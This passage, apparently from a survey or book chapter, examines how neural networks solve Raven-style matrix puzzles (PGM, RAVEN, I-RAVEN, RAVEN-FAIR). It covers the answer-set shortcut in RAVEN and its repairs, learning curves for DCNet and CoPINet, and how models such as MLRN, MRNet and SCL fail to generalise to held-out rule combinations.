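Zhang and colleagues removed these parts one after another to see what each contributed. Accuracy was 90.0% without the rule-guessing branch, 86.2% when they also went back to the ordinary loss, and 20.8% when they took out the contrast module as well. They concluded that explicitly contrasting answers was arguably crucial to reasoning in machines, as it is in people.

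Their results on PGM should have cast doubt on that conclusion. Removing the contrast module lowered accuracy by only nine points on PGM, from 51.0% to 42.1%, compared with 65 points on RAVEN. If the module mainly helped the network reason about rules, its effect would probably have been more similar on the two sets of puzzles. The difference probably comes from how RAVEN's generator makes the wrong answers.

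### The panel with the commonest values

RAVEN's generator makes each wrong answer by changing one attribute of the right one. The eight answers below follow the pattern of a set that Hu and colleagues show, with invented details:

| Answer | Shape | Size | Colour | Change from answer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pentagon | medium | black | none |
| 2 | pentagon | medium | light grey | colour |
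| 3 | pentagon | small | black | size |
| 4 | pentagon | large | black | size |
| 5 | circle | medium | black | shape |
| 6 | pentagon | medium | dark grey | colour |
| 7 | square | medium | black | shape |
| 8 | pentagon | medium | white | colour |

Six of the eight answer choices are pentagons, six are medium-sized and five are black. Only answer 1 has all three of these features, and it is the right answer, so you can find it without knowing anything about the matrix.

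The method sensibly aims to make solvers find every rule. Someone who works out only the colour from the matrix above can rule out answers 2, 6 and 8, which leaves five. Working out the shape as well still leaves three. Wang and Su had used the same method for puzzles meant for people, who would see only a few and probably not notice the pattern, but a network can learn it from 42,000 puzzles with the answers marked.

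Benny and colleagues found the flaw at about the same time and compared it to a badly written history quiz. The quiz asks when and where the Declaration of the Rights of Man appeared, and the choices are August 1789 in France, November 1789 in France, August 1784 in France and August 1789 in Italy. August, 1789 and France each appear in three of the four choices, so a student who picks the most common month, year and country can get full marks without knowing any history. Adding more choices of the same kind makes the pattern clearer, although extra choices normally make guessing harder.

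This also explains why CoPINet's contrast module could be so useful on RAVEN. The features shared by the eight answers are close to those of the right answer. Once the network has subtracted these shared features, only the wrong answers still stand out, each in one attribute.

### Solving the puzzles without the matrix

To test whether networks could learn this shortcut, Hu and colleagues trained two context-blind models, which received only the eight answer panels. CoPINet scored 94.2% when trained on the answers alone and 91.4% when trained on the whole sixteen-panel puzzle. ResNet scored 71.9% on the answers alone and 53.4% on the whole puzzle. Benny and colleagues got a similar result with their own ResNet, which scored 80.2% on the answers alone and 72.5% on the whole puzzle. Perhaps the pattern in the answers was easier for these networks to find without the matrix.

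CoPINet's 91.4% on RAVEN is no evidence of reasoning, because a context-blind network, which sees only the answer choices, can score higher. The ordinary CoPINet may still have used the matrix. RAVEN was published without a context-blind control, though Barrett and colleagues had run one on PGM the year before.

The flaw also explains an odd result in earlier work. Wang, Jamnik and Liò had decided against a network that treats the answer choices the same regardless of their order, because such networks overfitted badly on RAVEN. Hu and colleagues attribute the overfitting to the dataset, since a network of this kind is well suited to finding the panel with the most common values, wherever it is in the list.

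### The Attribute Bisection Tree

Hu and colleagues kept RAVEN's matrices and replaced the answers. They called the new dataset Impartial-RAVEN, or I-RAVEN, and the method the Attribute Bisection Tree. For a puzzle whose right answer is a medium black pentagon, it might work like this:

1. Choose three attributes and one new value for each, for example circle for the shape, light grey for the colour and large for the size.
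2. Copy the right answer and change the shape. There are now two answers, a pentagon and a circle, both medium and black.
3. Copy both and change the colour of the copies. There are now four answers, two black and two light grey.
4. Copy all four and change the size of the copies, which makes eight.

The final set contains every combination of two shapes (pentagon and circle), two colours (black and light grey) and two sizes (medium and large). Each value appears in four of the eight answers, so none is in the majority. Starting from any other answer in the set and swapping the old and new values would have produced the same eight. Hu and colleagues also give every wrong answer the same uniformity as the right one, so that a solver can't reject a panel just because it looks different.

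The difference between the two datasets is easier to see in a graph with a dot for each answer and a line between any two answers that differ in exactly one attribute. In the RAVEN example, answer 1 is joined to all seven others. Answers 2, 6 and 8 have three lines each, because they differ from one another only in colour, and the rest have two. The shortcut is to pick the answer with the most lines. In I-RAVEN the dots and lines form the corners and edges of a cube, so every answer has three lines.

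The repair makes the puzzles less demanding in one way, because the answers differ in only three attributes and a solver can ignore the rules on all the others. Partial knowledge also helps more than it did in the original RAVEN. Each of the three attributes that a solver works out halves the remaining answers, so knowing one value gives a 25% chance of guessing right and knowing two gives a 50% chance. In the RAVEN example, knowing the colour gives a 20% chance, and knowing the colour and the shape gives 33%.

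### Scores after the repair

| Network | RAVEN | I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|
| Context-blind CoPINet | 94.2% | 14.2% |
| Context-blind ResNet | 71.9% | 12.2% |
| CoPINet | 91.4% | 46.1% |
| ResNet | 53.4% | 40.3% |
| WReN | 14.7% | 23.8% |
| SRAN | 60.7% | 60.8% |

Without the matrix, both networks' accuracy fell to about chance. CoPINet's 14.2% is a little high for pure guessing on 14,000 test puzzles, so a clue may remain, though one too weak to matter much. For example, some values may be right more often than others.

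With the matrix, CoPINet's accuracy fell by half on the repaired dataset, to 46.1%. That is still far above the 14.2% it scored without the matrix, so it can use the matrix to some extent when the shortcut is gone. WReN's accuracy rose. WReN scores each answer separately, so it could never use the shortcut, and the new wrong answers are easier for such a network to tell from the right one.

The last network in the table, SRAN (Stratified Rule-Aware Network), is Hu and colleagues' own. It follows the same steps as the solution to the circle puzzle, where the two complete rows revealed a rule that the third row then had to fit:

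1. SRAN takes the first two rows together and produces a vector, $g$, that represents the rules they share.
2. It completes the third row with answer $k$, pairs that row with each of the first two, and averages the two resulting vectors to get $r_k$.
3. It scores the answer by the inner product $g \cdot r_k$, which is large when the two vectors are similar, and picks the answer with the highest score.

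SRAN produces each vector by combining information from single panels, whole rows and pairs of rows. It scored 36.7% on I-RAVEN with only single panels and 51.6% with only pairs of rows, compared with 60.8% with all three. Accuracy also varied by layout, from 78.2% on Center to 42.4% on 3×3Grid. SRAN achieved these scores using the knowledge that RAVEN's rules run only along rows. When it had to consider columns too, its accuracy fell by only 1.2 points.

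SRAN's scores on the two datasets are almost identical, as expected for a network that never compares the answers with one another at test time. CoPINet scored 31 points higher than SRAN on the original RAVEN but 15 points lower on I-RAVEN. The flaw had therefore distorted comparisons between networks as well as comparisons with people.

### RAVEN-FAIR, a looser repair

Benny and colleagues called their corrected version RAVEN-FAIR. Their program starts with the right answer and changes one of its attributes to make a wrong one. It then repeatedly picks any answer already in the set and changes one attribute to make another, discarding any new panel that also solves the puzzle, until there are eight answers. The right answer may differ by a single attribute from one other answer or from several, so it is no longer always the one most like the rest.

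The right answer is still at the centre more often than it should be, because it is in the set from the beginning and so has the most chances to be picked. If we count only the links the program creates, the right answer has an average of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/7, or about 2.6, compared with 1.75 across all eight answers. The first wrong answer also averages 2.6, which limits how much a network can gain from the clue. Yang and Kunda make the same point in general terms. Someone could learn to favour the best-connected answer by seeing thousands of RAVEN-FAIR puzzles, though the answers to a single puzzle reveal almost nothing.

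Benny and colleagues compared four ways of making wrong answers by training ResNets on each:

| How the wrong answers are made | Answers only | All sixteen panels at once | One answer at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the right answer (RAVEN) | 80.2% | 72.5% | 40.4% |
| Change any answer already in the set (RAVEN-FAIR) | 17.2% | 24.5% | 58.4% |
| Choose random panels of the same kind | 13.1% | 52.8% | 82.9% |
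| Choose random panels of any kind | 13.5% | 81.6% | 94.4% |

Random wrong answers don't reveal the right one, but they make the puzzles too easy. Wrong answers similar to the right one make the puzzles harder, but a solver may be able to pick out the answer that the others resemble. The context-blind test gave scores of 17.2% on RAVEN-FAIR and 18.6% on PGM, and Benny and colleagues consider both acceptable. Małkiński and Mańdziuk are stricter and recommend I-RAVEN, because context-blind networks do no better than chance on it. They later based their own benchmark, A-I-RAVEN, on I-RAVEN.

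I-RAVEN's method shows that wrong answers can resemble the right one without revealing it, so I-RAVEN's advice seems better. The 17.2% is also the result of only one ResNet. A network better at comparing panels, as CoPINet was on the original RAVEN, might score higher.

Benny and colleagues suggest having networks score each answer separately as a second safeguard. When they removed CoPINet's contrast module to make it work this way, its score on the original RAVEN fell to 18.4%. Losing the shortcut doesn't explain the whole drop, because the same change lowered CoPINet's score on PGM from 56.4% to 42.7%, so the module must also help in legitimate ways.

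### The claims of superhuman performance

Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2019 that CoPINet "surpasses human performance on RAVEN", with 91.4% against 84.4%. They added that the comparison was unfair, since the people had not had anything like the network's training. It was even less fair than they knew, because the training had also given the network a chance to learn the shortcut. CoPINet scored only 46.1% on I-RAVEN, so the claim does not hold.

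A few months later, Zhuo and Kankanhalli (2020) reported in *Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices with Neural Networks* that a ResNet-50 had also passed the human average, scoring 86.3%. They had first trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and without that step it scored 70.6%. They took the improvement as a sign that such pretraining helps a network generalise, even though photographs look nothing like the puzzles. But the network received all sixteen panels at once and could compare the answers freely, so the pretraining may only have helped it find the shortcut. Its lead over people was also less than two points, well within the likely margin of error of the human score.

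Researchers continued to report scores above 90% on the original RAVEN, including 93.6% for DCNet, which has a contrast module like CoPINet's. Małkiński and Mańdziuk call results on that version inconclusive and potentially misleading. They are right about networks that compare the answers, but Odouard and Mitchell (2022) point out in *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* that the flaw does not affect a network that scores each answer on its own. Benny and colleagues' network MRNet worked that way and reached 84.0% on the original RAVEN, almost exactly the human average.

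Other networks have since beaten the published human score of 84.4% on the repaired datasets. MRNet scored 86.8% on RAVEN-FAIR, and the Scattering Compositional Learner scored 95.0% on I-RAVEN. So the flaw undermines the particular claims of 2019 and 2020, but not the broader claim that networks can beat that score. The score is a poor baseline for the repaired puzzles, though, because the people tested answered the original ones. A person who finds only some of the rules has a better chance of guessing right on I-RAVEN, so people might well score higher there.

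## How many training puzzles the models need

PGM has 1.2 million training puzzles in each split, and RAVEN has 42,000. A network may need more or fewer puzzles than these, depending on its design, the accuracy wanted and the help it gets in training. To find out how many it needs, researchers train the same network on sets of different sizes and plot a learning curve, which shows test accuracy against the number of training puzzles.

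A solver may train on more puzzles than it needs. Sinha, Webb and Cohen (2020) write in *A Memory-Augmented Neural Network Model of Abstract Rule Learning* that the best solvers typically require about a million training examples. One network they mention, Jahrens and Martinetz's, trained on PGM's 1.2 million puzzles and scored 98%. They also mention the Scattering Compositional Learner, which scored 95.0% on I-RAVEN. I-RAVEN keeps RAVEN's matrices and changes only the answer choices, so that network had at most 42,000 training puzzles. Its score shows that 42,000 can be enough even without RAVEN's shortcut, but a single score can't show whether 10,000 would also have been enough.

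### How often a network meets each rule

The number of puzzles is also a poor guide to how much practice a network gets on any one rule. PGM's puzzles have 1.37 rules on average, and there are 29 possible triples, so each triple turns up in about

$$\frac{1{,}200{,}000 \times 1.37}{29} \approx 57{,}000$$

training puzzles. A network therefore has tens of thousands of different examples from which to learn what, say, an XOR on line type looks like.

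RAVEN has more rules per puzzle than PGM. Its 42,000 training puzzles contain 264,000 rules. With four relations and five attributes, there can be at most 20 kinds of rule, so each kind occurs at least 13,000 times on average. RAVEN's training set is 1/29 the size of PGM's, but by this count each kind of rule appears about a quarter as often. This comparison somewhat favors RAVEN, because many of its rules only keep an attribute constant.

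Networks also go over the same puzzles many times. Hahne, Lüddecke and colleagues (2019), in *Attention on Abstract Visual Reasoning*, trained a network on PGM for 45 passes, which gave 54 million presentations, or about 2.6 million per triple. Extra passes take computing time but require no new puzzles, so only different puzzles count in learning curves. Even these counts are enormous by human standards, since Raven's three tests together have fewer than 150 problems.

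### DCNet and its two contrasts

*Effective Abstract Reasoning with Dual-Contrast Network* (Zhuo and Kankanhalli, 2022), which introduced DCNet, has the most detailed learning curves. Like CoPINet, DCNet trains only on the images and the position of the right answer. It makes two comparisons, one between rows and one between answers.

DCNet puts each answer into the gap in turn, which gives eight versions of the third row, and an image network turns every row into a set of features, $f$. The rule contrast then subtracts the average of the two complete rows:

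$$g_k = f(\text{row 3 with answer } k) - \frac{f(\text{row 1}) + f(\text{row 2})}{2}$$

Suppose one of the features measured the change in grey between the last two panels of a row. In the PGM puzzle built earlier, the change is 1 in both complete rows. The third row's second panel has grey 8, so an answer with grey 9 also gives a change of 1, and the subtraction leaves 0. An answer with grey 3 gives a change of −5, and the subtraction leaves −6. An answer that follows the rule should therefore leave little behind. (DCNet learns its own features, which need not be anything so tidy.)

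The choice contrast works like CoPINet's contrast module and subtracts what the eight results, $g_1$ to $g_8$, have in common.

DCNet does the same with the columns, adds the row and column results, and uses a small network to turn the sum into a score for each answer.

### The learning curve on PGM

Zhuo and Kankanhalli trained DCNet and CoPINet on random subsets of PGM's neutral split and tested them on the full test set each time. Each subset is a quarter of the size of the next. The second column gives the average number of puzzles in which each triple appears, by the same calculation as above:

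| Training puzzles | Puzzles per triple | CoPINet | DCNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 293 | 14 | 14.7% | 15.9% |
| 1,172 | 55 | 15.5% | 18.8% |
| 4,688 | 220 | 18.4% | 25.8% |
| 18,750 | 890 | 22.1% | 34.0% |
| 75,000 | 3,500 | 32.4% | 43.1% |
| 300,000 | 14,000 | 43.9% | 50.3% |
| 1,200,000 | 57,000 | 56.4% | 68.6% |

With 14 examples of each triple, both networks score close to chance. A more useful baseline than chance is the 22.4% that Barrett and colleagues' context-blind network scored from the answer panels alone. DCNet passes this score with 4,688 training puzzles, but CoPINet does not until it has 75,000. The context-blind network trained on all 1.2 million puzzles and would probably have scored lower with fewer, so DCNet and CoPINet may have begun to use the matrix with somewhat fewer puzzles than this comparison suggests.

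DCNet scored 43.1% with 75,000 training puzzles, about what CoPINet scored with 300,000. So the amount of data needed depends partly on the network's design.

Neither curve levels off. The last fourfold increase in training puzzles raised DCNet's accuracy by 18.3 points, more than any earlier one. Both networks would probably improve further with more than 1.2 million puzzles, but these results are not enough to estimate how many DCNet would need to reach 90%.

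### The learning curve on RAVEN

On RAVEN, each subset is half the size of the next:

| Training puzzles | Per layout | CoPINet | DCNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 658 | 94 | 44.5% | 60.1% |
| 1,316 | 188 | 57.7% | 71.9% |
| 2,625 | 375 | 65.6% | 79.8% |
| 5,250 | 750 | 74.5% | 84.4% |
| 10,500 | 1,500 | 80.9% | 88.0% |
| 21,000 | 3,000 | 86.4% | 91.3% |
| 42,000 | 6,000 | 91.4% | 93.9% |

DCNet scored higher after training on 658 RAVEN puzzles than after training on 300,000 PGM puzzles. It matched the published human score of 84.4% on RAVEN with an eighth of the training set. Each doubling of the RAVEN training data cut its errors by 23% to 30%.

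But both networks compare the answers with one another, so they can use RAVEN's shortcut, and the curves may largely show how quickly they learn it. Zhuo and Kankanhalli's own test of DCNet's parts makes this more likely:

| Version of DCNet | RAVEN | PGM |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 93.6% | 68.6% |
| Without the rule contrast | 92.7% | 63.5% |
| Without the choice contrast | 36.5% | 57.8% |

On RAVEN, DCNet loses little accuracy without the part that checks the third row against the other two, but 57 points without the part that compares the answers. This may be partly because, as Zhuo and Kankanhalli argue, RAVEN's wrong answers are so similar to the right one that a network has to compare them to tell them apart. But the same similarity also gives the right answer away, and CoPINet had already scored 94.2% when shown only the answer choices.

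In the published equations, the first two rows and columns enter only through the rule contrast. Removing the contrast should therefore leave the network with only the third row, the third column and the answers, and without four of the eight context panels. The version without it still scored 92.7% on a test that supposedly requires solvers to find the rule in the two complete rows.

The same version scored 63.5% on PGM, so the PGM curve is also imperfect evidence of rule-finding. Someone who sees only greys 7 and 8 in the last row can often guess that 9 comes next. Still, using PGM's answer panels alone yields only about 20%, so most of DCNet's accuracy there must come from the matrix. Repeating the RAVEN curve on I-RAVEN would help show how much of it reflects rule-finding, but the survey by Małkiński and Mańdziuk lists no I-RAVEN score for DCNet.

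### ARNe, which needs either rule labels or more puzzles

Hahne and colleagues trained ARNe (Attention Relation Network) for 45 passes. ARNe adds a Transformer, the design behind modern language models, to WReN. The Transformer's attention mechanism adjusts the representation of each panel based on the other eight before the network compares them. Like WReN, ARNe scores each answer separately.

ARNe scored 88.2% on PGM's neutral split after training on all 1.2 million puzzles and 87.6% after training on 420,000 (35%). With 240,000 (20%), it scored only about 57%. Its accuracy therefore barely improves beyond 420,000 puzzles, whereas DCNet's is still rising at 1.2 million.

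ARNe's efficiency depends on rule labels. When Hahne and colleagues trained it on the right answers alone, it scored 12.6% with all 1.2 million puzzles, no better than guessing. The position of the right answer gives only three bits (one choice out of eight), while a rule label adds twelve digits that describe the puzzle directly. DCNet trains without rule labels, so the number of puzzles it needs is not comparable with ARNe's.

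Accuracy also depends on the training settings. When trained on 35% of the data, ARNe scored between 78.3% and 87.6%, depending on the amount of dropout and whether a marker separated the context panels from the answer. On the full set, similar changes shifted its accuracy by about one point. Zhuo and Kankanhalli kept the same settings for every subset, so their curves may exaggerate how badly networks do with few puzzles.

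ARNe scored 19.7% on RAVEN with the standard 10,000 puzzles per layout, and 92.2% when Hahne and colleagues increased that to 50,000. ARNe never compares the answers, so it can't have used the shortcut, and its scores are better evidence about learning from RAVEN than the DCNet curve is. They don't show that RAVEN is too small in general, because Benny and colleagues' MRNet, which also scores answers separately, reached 84.0% on the standard set. Małkiński and Mańdziuk consider ARNe's attention mechanism promising but inefficient in its use of examples.

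### Getting more from the same puzzles

An easier way to enlarge a training set is to alter the puzzles it already contains, which researchers call data augmentation. Małkiński and Mańdziuk flip, rotate or shift all sixteen panels of a puzzle in the same way, or cut every panel into blocks and shuffle the blocks identically. If the shapes in a puzzle get darker along each row, they still do after every panel is mirrored, and the same answer is still right. Flips and quarter turns alone produce eight versions of most puzzles.

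They report that augmentation improves accuracy whatever the network and training method. Combined with their own training method, which uses rule labels, it raised SRAN's accuracy on I-RAVEN from 60.8% to 73.3%, CoPINet's from 46.1% to 57.1% and the Scattering Compositional Learner's from 95.0% to 96.8%. These figures don't separate the effect of augmentation from that of the labels. All three networks also had the full training set, so the figures don't show how many fewer puzzles a network would need with augmentation.

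Kim, Shin and colleagues (2020) trained CoPINet on only 14 to 651 RAVEN puzzles in *Few-shot Visual Reasoning with Meta-analogical Contrastive Learning*. Their method makes several puzzles out of one by replacing a context panel with noise. The altered puzzle still follows the same rules, so they train the network to represent it the same way as the original. In the most successful variant, called generative analogy, the network must also redraw the original panels from the altered puzzle.

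| Training puzzles | CoPINet | Best variant with the same batch size | Generative analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 6.3% | 7.7% | 6.5% |
| 35 | 11.1% | 14.1% | 19.0% |
| 77 | 13.5% | 21.3% | 27.3% |
| 161 | 21.0% | 27.3% | 40.1% |
| 322 | 29.5% | 35.5% | 52.0% |
| 651 | 40.3% | 48.8% | 62.0% |

The batch size is the number of puzzles a network processes before each adjustment of its weights. Generative analogy used batches of 2 because it needed more memory, while the other networks used 32. With 651 puzzles, it therefore made about 326 adjustments per pass, compared with about 21 for the others. In a separate test on shapes absent from training, plain CoPINet scored 25.0% with batches of 32 and 48.8% with batches of 2, so some of generative analogy's lead in the table may come from its smaller batches. Comparing it with the middle column is fairer, and there the extra puzzles add about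 eight points at 651.

The scores with 14 training puzzles also cast doubt on the results for the smallest sets, because they are about half what guessing would give. And these are original RAVEN puzzles, so a network that gets better at comparing versions of a puzzle may just be learning the shortcut sooner. DCNet did almost as well without altered copies, scoring 60.1% with 658 puzzles.

### Learning without the answers

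Some networks learn from puzzles without being given the answers, so the number of puzzles a network needs can differ from the number of answers it needs. In their 2020 paper, Zhuo and Kankanhalli trained a network this way on RAVEN, and it scored 28.5%, more than twice what guessing would give.

Their later method, NCD (Noisy Contrast and Decentralization), which Małkiński and Mańdziuk describe, creates its own labels. It trains a network to distinguish the two complete rows of a puzzle from the eight versions of the third row. The correct third row gets the wrong label, but the other seven are labeled correctly, so over many puzzles the network can learn what a proper row looks like. At test time it picks the answer whose row looks most like a complete one.

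NCD, which trains without the answers, scored 47.6% on PGM's neutral split and 48.2% on I-RAVEN. CoPINet, which was trained with the right answer to every puzzle, scored 46.1% on I-RAVEN. So for a network like CoPINet, the answers may help less in training than the puzzles, which already contain two correct rows each.

### Teaching a network to see first

Unlabelled panels can also teach a network to see before it starts on the puzzles. Steenbrugge, Leroux and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Generalization for Abstract Reasoning Tasks Using Disentangled Feature Representations*, replaced WReN's image network with one that they had trained separately to compress PGM's panels. An encoder turns a panel, $x$, into a list of 64 numbers, $z$, and a decoder tries to redraw the panel from the list. Training maximises

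$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

The first term rewards accurate redrawing. The second is a penalty that grows as the encoder's lists depart from a standard bell-curve distribution in which all the numbers vary independently. A high $\beta$ gives the penalty more weight and encourages the encoder to use each number for one property of the image, which researchers call a disentangled representation. For example, one number came to track the colour or presence of the large diamond line, and another the shape in one place.

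The penalty makes the encoder simplify, and it drops small, pale shapes first because they have little effect on the redrawn image as a whole. But a puzzle's answer may depend on those shapes. Steenbrugge and colleagues therefore started with $\beta$ at 0.5, so that the encoder learned the details, and then gradually raised $\beta$ to 4.

With the new encoder, WReN's accuracy rose from 27.2% to 36.8% on held-out attribute pairs and from 19.0% to 24.6% on held-out triples, but only from 62.6% to 64.2% on the neutral split. WReN still trained on 1.2 million puzzles in every case, so the experiment shows better transfer to unfamiliar puzzles but doesn't show that WReN needs less data. Małkiński and Mańdziuk report that other research has found that disentangled representations also improve sample efficiency.

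### Practice or reasoning

The cognitive scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that so much training defeats the purpose of the test. People learn to form abstractions and analogies by living in the world, she says, and Raven's test samples this general skill. After extensive training on the test, a high score is no longer good evidence of the skill. In her view, the networks that do well after such training can't transfer what they learned to any other task, so it is unclear whether they bring machines any closer to general abilities.

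Małkiński and Mańdziuk describe a matrix solver that, with some adjustment, also learned to pick the odd one out of a set of similar shapes. They present it as an exception, and say that transfer between really different kinds of reasoning puzzle was still unexplored.

The AI researcher François Chollet has proposed a definition of intelligence that turns the objection into a measure. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience and how far the tasks require it to generalise. Skill alone doesn't measure intelligence, because unlimited priors or experience can give a system almost any level of skill. By this definition, if two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar experience, the more intelligent one ends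 up more skilled.

On this definition, a learning curve is more informative than a final score. DCNet and CoPINet started with random weights and trained on the same numbers of puzzles, and DCNet learned more from them. But its designers built in the knowledge that a correct third row should resemble the other two, which is a large part of what a test-taker has to work out. Anyone applying Chollet's measure would have to account for this before concluding that DCNet is more intelligent.

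Not everyone fully accepts the definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, agrees that training data and prior knowledge can inflate a skill, but doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) welcomes judging training by its efficiency rather than its results, partly because judging by results favours large companies with more data. The practice objection depends only on the weaker claim that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence, which both papers accept.

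The best reply to the objection is that counting only the training puzzles makes people look more efficient than they are. A network starts with random weights, so it has to learn to recognise edges, circles and matching colours from the puzzles, along with the rules. An adult taking Raven's test already has years of practice at seeing, counting and comparing. Barrett and colleagues contrast this everyday experience with their networks' narrow training.

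Evidence from animals complicates the reply a little. *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts* (Stabinger, Peer and colleagues, 2020) reviews experiments in which pigeons, rats, bees and ducklings learned to tell "same" from "different". Pigeons could also apply the idea to shapes they had not seen in training. A duckling has not had years of experience, so experience can't be the whole explanation. Evolution may have supplied the rest, which Chollet would count among an animal's priors, and an untrained network has nothing comparable.

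One way to test the reply is to give a network some of this background and check whether it needs fewer puzzles. Results so far are mixed. Pretraining on photographs raised a ResNet's score on RAVEN by almost 16 points, but RAVEN's shortcut makes the gain hard to interpret. Steenbrugge and colleagues gave WReN an encoder that already represented PGM's shapes and lines, and WReN's accuracy on familiar puzzles rose by less than two points. One would expect a bigger improvement if WReN's main difficulty were learning to recognize shapes and lines, though the test is imperfect because the encoder tends to lose pale shapes.

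Sinha, Webb and Cohen's experiment supports the reply better. They used much simpler matrices, with two rows of three symbols and a single rule, the distribution of three values. If the first row contains a diamond, a triangle and a circle, and the second contains a circle and a diamond, the missing symbol is a triangle. Their network, ESBN (Emergent Symbol Binding Network), has two separate streams. One turns each image into a vector and stores it in a memory. The other learns how to solve the puzzle, using only the labels under which the images are stored. Because this second stream never handles the images directly, it can't learn a rule that holds only for diamonds.

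In the hardest condition, ESBN trained on puzzles made from just three symbols and had to solve puzzles made from 97 others. Three symbols can be ordered in six ways in each row, so only 6 × 6 = 36 training puzzles are possible. Sinha and colleagues report nearly perfect accuracy on the new symbols, while two standard networks with other kinds of memory failed to generalise in this way. However, a separate network had already learned to encode all 100 symbols, including those in the test. With this pretrained encoder and a suitable design, 36 puzzles were enough to learn one rule. Nobody has shown the same for PGM, whose puzzles combine up to four of 29 possible triples and include distracting changes.

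The reply is right that comparing 1.2 million puzzles for a network with none for a person is unfair, but this only explains why networks need so many puzzles. It doesn't show that their scores mean what a person's do. People have years of experience but have seen almost no matrix puzzles, so they must apply knowledge gained elsewhere to do well. A network trains only on matrix puzzles from the same generator as the test, so it can do well on PGM's neutral split or the standard RAVEN test without that kind of transfer.

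## Networks that master familiar puzzles and fail on unfamiliar ones

PGM's held-out splits require at least some transfer. WReN scored below 20% on four of them, compared with 62.6% on the neutral split. Later networks raised the neutral score to 98% and above but made very little progress on those four. Three later networks, MLRN, MRNet and SCL, improve on WReN in different ways, yet they fail on mostly the same splits.

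### MLRN: more than one round of comparison

WReN compares the panels in pairs and immediately adds up the results, which leaves a single vector for the whole matrix. Jahrens and Martinetz's network, MLRN (Multi-Layer Relation Network), keeps a separate sum for each panel:

$$v_i' = \sum_{j} g(v_i, v_j)$$

The new vector, $v_i'$, describes panel $i$ in relation to the others. MLRN then compares these new vectors in the same way, and it adds everything up only after the last round. In the second round, a comparison between the second and third panels of a row can use information about how each relates to the first, which helps with rules such as XOR that involve all three.

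Going from one round to three raised accuracy on single-rule XOR puzzles from 69.2% to 78.1%, but accuracy on the whole test set only from 82.3% to 84.3%. Colour was holding the network back, at about 72%. Jahrens and Martinetz suspected that the image network was losing the greys before the comparisons began, so they replaced the brightness of each pixel, $x$, with 20 numbers that peak at different levels of brightness, $c_j$:

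$$\tilde{x}_j = \exp\left(-\frac{(x - c_j)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

With five numbers instead of 20, the peaks would be at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At the chosen width (σ = 0.28), a pixel of brightness 0.5 would become roughly (0, 0, 0.2, 1, 0.2), and one of brightness 0 roughly (0, 0.2, 1, 0.2, 0). Two greys that used to differ slightly in one number now differ in several. This change, called Magnitude Encoding, raised accuracy to 93.8% on colour and 96.4% on the whole test set. Using a different optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, raised accuracy on the whole set to 98.0%.

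The extra rounds may matter less than the network's name suggests, since a version with one round and ordinary pixels scored 94.1% with the new optimiser. Training was also unreliable, and about half the runs with Magnitude Encoding did no better than runs without it.

### MRNet: rows and columns at three resolutions

Benny and colleagues built the layout of the matrix into MRNet (Multi-scale Relation Network). It processes whole rows and columns, three panels at a time, and describes every panel at three resolutions: as a 20×20 grid of features, as a 5×5 grid, and as a single vector with no grid at all. At each resolution, MRNet turns the three rows into sets of features, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, and measures how much they disagree:

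$$d = (x_1 - x_2)^2 + (x_2 - x_3)^2 + (x_3 - x_1)^2$$

Suppose again that one feature measures the change in grey between the last two panels of a row. If the change is 1 in all three rows, $d$ is 0. If a wrong answer makes the change −5 in the third row, $d$ is 0 + 36 + 36 = 72. MRNet does the same for the columns and combines the results from all three resolutions into a score. When Benny and colleagues replaced the squared differences with simple addition, accuracy on the neutral split fell from 93.4% to 83.2%.

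On PGM, MRNet's coarsest resolution became best at rules about lines, which span the whole panel, and its finest at rules about shapes, which sit in particular places. MRNet was the first network to do slightly worse with rule labels (92.6%) than without them.

### SCL: one small network for every attribute

Wu, Grosse and colleagues (2020), in *The Scattering Compositional Learner*, wanted a network that would learn what a progression is, rather than learning separately about colours that get darker and shapes that get bigger. Their network, SCL, scores an answer like this:

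1. An image network turns each of the nine panels into 80 numbers.
2. SCL splits the 80 numbers into ten groups of eight and passes every group through the same small attribute network.
3. It joins the outputs into 80 new numbers per panel. Ideally, each of them tracks one property, such as the size of the shape on the left.
4. It takes the first number from all nine panels and passes these nine values through a small relation network, which returns five numbers. It repeats this for the second number, the third and so on, always with the same relation network.
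5. A last network turns the 80 × 5 = 400 results into a score.

The network therefore uses the same weights for a progression in size and a progression in colour. When Wu and colleagues gave each group its own weights, the network could not learn the task.

Sharing also keeps SCL small. It has 137,286 parameters, compared with 19.5 million for MRNet and 44 million for SRAN. Of the 17 networks whose sizes Małkiński and Mańdziuk compared in their survey, SCL was the smallest and had the best score on I-RAVEN, 95.0%. When Wu and colleagues hid the matrix on the original RAVEN, SCL scored 12.2%, no better than guessing, so its I-RAVEN score did not come from clues in the answers.

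### High scores on one split and low scores on another

The survey by Małkiński and Mańdziuk collects published test scores on PGM. The SCL row comes from their own experiments, in which they trained SCL on the right answers alone. Wu and colleagues reported 88.9% for SCL on the neutral split and did not test the other splits. The table also includes NCD, which learns from puzzles without being given the answers.

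| Network | Neutral | Interpolation | Extrapolation | Held-out shape-colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLRN | 98.0% | 57.8% | 14.9% | – |
| MRNet | 93.4% | 68.1% | 19.2% | 16.9% |
| SCL | 85.6% | 55.8% | 17.3% | 12.7% |
| WReN | 62.6% | 64.4% | 17.2% | 12.5% |
| NCD | 47.6% | 47.0% | 24.9% | – |

MLRN has the highest neutral score in the table and the lowest extrapolation score, which is less than a percentage point above that of a context-blind network. It also scores lower than WReN on interpolation. SCL scored 96.9% on the validation puzzles of the shape-colour split, where the rules are familiar, and 12.7% on the test puzzles.

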